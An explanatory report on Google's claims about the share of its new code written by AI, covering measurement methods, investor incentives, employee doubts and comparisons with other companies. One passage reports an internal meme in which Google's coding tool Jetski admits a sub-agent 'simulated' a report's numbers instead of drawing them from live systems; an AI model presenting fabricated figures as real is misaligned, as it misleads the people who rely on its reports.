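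Independent evidence supports the claim about adoption. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the functions contributed by US developers at the end of 2024, close to Pichai's figure from that autumn, though the two figures may use different units. The study also conservatively estimated that AI had increased the volume of those contributions by only 2.4%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes company percentages like Google's as measuring "adoption rather than effect".

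### Advanced autocomplete

Many programmers thought the 2024 figure had a less dramatic explanation. In a chat group for users of the programming language Clojure, Benjamin shared a Google employee's comment from the forum Hacker News (Zach, bdbrodie and Benjamin, 2024). The employee had just spent a day writing what Google might call AI-generated code, and described the completion tool as "basically just good at finishing the lines I'm writing". For example, it could complete "function getAc" as "function getActionHandler()" and perhaps add the right arguments.

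In his essay *The Post-Developer Era*, the web developer Josh W. Comeau accepted Google's 25% figure but stressed that a skilled developer was guiding the AI, editing its output and mixing it with their own code. As far as he knew, developers were still creating 100% of Google's code.

For 2024 this objection is largely right. Completion was the main AI feature in Google's editor, and its estimated share with pastes counted is alone close to Pichai's "more than a quarter". Nikolov and colleagues put Smart Paste's contribution at only about 2% in January 2025. But the employee's description was already becoming an understatement, because accepted suggestions were getting longer.

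One commenter on Lobsters went further, vaguely recalling a Google employee saying that the company counted any computer-generated code as AI, including conventional autocomplete and project templates. The claim is second-hand, and nothing in the published measurements supports it.

The objection came up again with the 75% figure. On Hacker News, a commenter called wizeyone argued that if accepting a four-character suggestion counts, GitHub Copilot users had passed 90% the year before. Counting characters already avoids this problem, because a four-character suggestion adds only four characters to AI's total, but counting changes that involve AI would not. The commenter preferred to count functions in which AI wrote more than half of the body before any human edits.

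By then Google's engineers were also using agents, though people disagreed about how much. Willison (2026), an independent programmer and blogger, documented a public argument about this from that April. Steve Yegge, a former Google engineer, had heard from a friend who was a director at Google that adoption there was no better than elsewhere. By Yegge's account, about 20% of engineers were heavy users of agents, 20% refused to use AI tools, and 60% used chat tools or similar tools.

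Addy Osmani replied on Google's behalf that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called Yegge's post "completely false". A week later Yegge wrote that employees from several parts of Google had anonymously supported the gist of his post.

Yegge's percentages are weak evidence because they came from one conversation. Osmani's number would include even an engineer who runs an agent once a week and otherwise relies on chat, so both accounts could be partly true. But if tens of thousands of engineers use agents at all, autocomplete no longer accounts for all of the 75%.

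Comeau's point about who directs the work is stronger. Willison made a similar point in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), an NPR report. He thought AI could plausibly write a high percentage of code, but expected companies to need at least as many people as before, because an engineer's job is to "deliver systems that solve problems".

### A message to investors and customers

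Google sells AI coding tools and has to justify enormous spending on AI, so it benefits from a high figure. McKenna noted at the time that critics were accusing technology companies of "blowing AI smoke on earnings calls" without showing gains in productivity or savings. Pichai's statement that AI generated a quarter of all new code at Google looked like a concrete answer. Alphabet's shares rose about 6% the next morning, but the company had also just reported 35% growth in cloud revenue, so the coding figure probably contributed little to the rise.

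Willison (2025) observed that the idea of AI writing 90% of code had come mostly from people who sell AI tools, but that he was now hearing it from more credible sources. One was Armin Ronacher, creator of the web framework Flask, who put AI's share above 90% for one component at his new company. A seller's interest in a high number is therefore a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the number implausible.

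Greg Wilson argues in *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) that measuring only the inputs that rise, while ignoring downsides that also rise, is marketing. Google's announcements are open to this criticism because the executives gave AI's share of the code without figures for defects or review time.

Pressure from managers can also raise the share. According to a former employee quoted in *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, Google considers AI use in performance reviews. That would give engineers a reason to let an agent make small edits they could type just as quickly.

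Google's engineers have nevertheless published formulas and some unflattering numbers. Tabachnyk and Nikolov reported in 2022 that AI generated 3% of new code, and Nikolov and colleagues reported that it helped resolve only a little over 8% of code review comments. Pichai told investors "more than a quarter" when he could have quoted the 50% that Chandra and Tabachnyk had already published.

This record makes the early figures more credible but supports the later ones much less, because Google does not seem to have published anything comparable for the 50% it gave to analysts or the 75% it announced to cloud customers.

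### Doubts among Google's employees

404 Media (2026), a technology news site, reported in June that Google employees were mocking the company's AI tools on Memegen, an internal message board. One post showed an employee asking Jetski, Google's internal coding tool, where the numbers in a report came from. Jetski replied that a sub-agent had "simulated" them instead of taking them from live systems. The post received more than 400 upvotes.

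Another meme, with more than 160, was about code review. It showed the author of a change list as a dancing Barbie "vibe coding" massive changes (letting AI write them with little scrutiny) and the reviewers as a grim-looking Oppenheimer.

One employee told 404 Media that AI had relieved the pressure of writing code but that "everything else has become the bottleneck", including tests, build times and human review. He said he could easily have AI generate 100 individual tasks, but finishing the job still needed people and took as long as ever. He also described pressure to exaggerate how long projects would have taken without AI.

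A Google spokesperson replied that the company encourages engineers to criticize its internal tools and improves them in response. The spokesperson also said it was critical to "maintain humans in the loop". Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media later wrote that, after publication, Google asked the site to use a version of the statement without that phrase (quoted in Willison, 2026).

These memes are poor evidence of how many employees dislike the tools, though Futurism suggested that Google's workforce was unenthusiastic about AI. Maiberg had seen dozens but could not confirm the total, which one employee estimated as "high hundreds / thousands" over a year. Even 400 upvotes equal only about 1% of the 40,000 engineers who, according to Osmani, use agents every week. Many people who agree with a meme never vote on it, and people who enjoy a joke about a tool may still find it useful.

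The complaint about review is easier to support, because there is similar evidence from other companies. *Vibe Coding* describes data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers had become more productive, but review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster than productivity. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) suggests that review gets harder partly because reviewers have no colleague to ask about the reasons for a change once an agent's session ends, as they would with a human author.

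None of this contradicts the 75%. Reviewers would have less to complain about if AI were writing only a little of the code.

Three former employees told Bloomberg that several teams at Google DeepMind, including people working on Gemini, used Claude Code, a coding agent from Google's rival Anthropic. Google barred most other staff from using it because of security concerns, though they could request exceptions. Android Authority, citing The Information, wrote that DeepMind engineers considered the latest Claude Code models better than similar Gemini models. In a leaked memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution".

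Pichai conceded the weakness on Alphabet's earnings call in July 2026, naming "coding and agentic coding" as an area where Google needed to improve (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*). The next month, three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the Gemini 3.5 Pro model was delayed because the company had failed to prioritize AI coding abilities. All these judgements predate the Gemini 4 models, which Google began releasing in the autumn.

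A company can have AI write three quarters of its new code without having the best coding model. But the reports make the 75% figure less persuasive as an advertisement for Google's tools, particularly since Pichai's statement doesn't make clear whether the figure includes code from Claude Code. Most employees could not use Claude Code, so it probably contributed little.

### Comparisons with other companies

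In autumn 2025, Google appeared far behind Anthropic. Ashkenazi had said that AI generated nearly half of Google's code, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code within his company. When the interviewer asked him to confirm this, Amodei limited the claim to "many teams".

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code base. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted scripts that people run once and throw away. Anthropic was level with Google by the first count and far ahead by the second. Greenblatt's numbers are uncertain because he relied partly on private conversations, but Anthropic had no precise public figure to compare them with. Boris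 Cherny, who leads its Claude Code unit, told NPR that October that the company was "still working on the science" of measuring AI's share.

Throwaway scripts can greatly raise the share because AI makes them so easy to write. If engineers keep writing 100 lines by hand and also have AI write 900 lines of small scripts that they would not have written themselves, AI's share is 90%, although it has not replaced any handwritten lines. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, it would make the company's engineers less than twice as productive. He still thought the share of merged lines was worth tracking, as long as a company explains exactly how it measures it.

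*Agentic process evidence* warns that Google's 75% is not the same measurement as the figure given by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of Microsoft's repositories. This is a problem for any ranking that includes both companies. Nadella's wording could cover all the code in a repository, including code from before the AI tools existed. If four fifths of a repository is old code written by people, AI could have written every new line and still account for only 20% of the total.

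EconoTimes compared Google's figure with a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. "Assisted" could include code that a person typed after asking a chatbot for advice, which would raise the number. The respondents were also estimating from memory, and all had used AI at work in the past year. Google's 75% could be higher because its engineers rely more on AI, or because the two figures measure different things.
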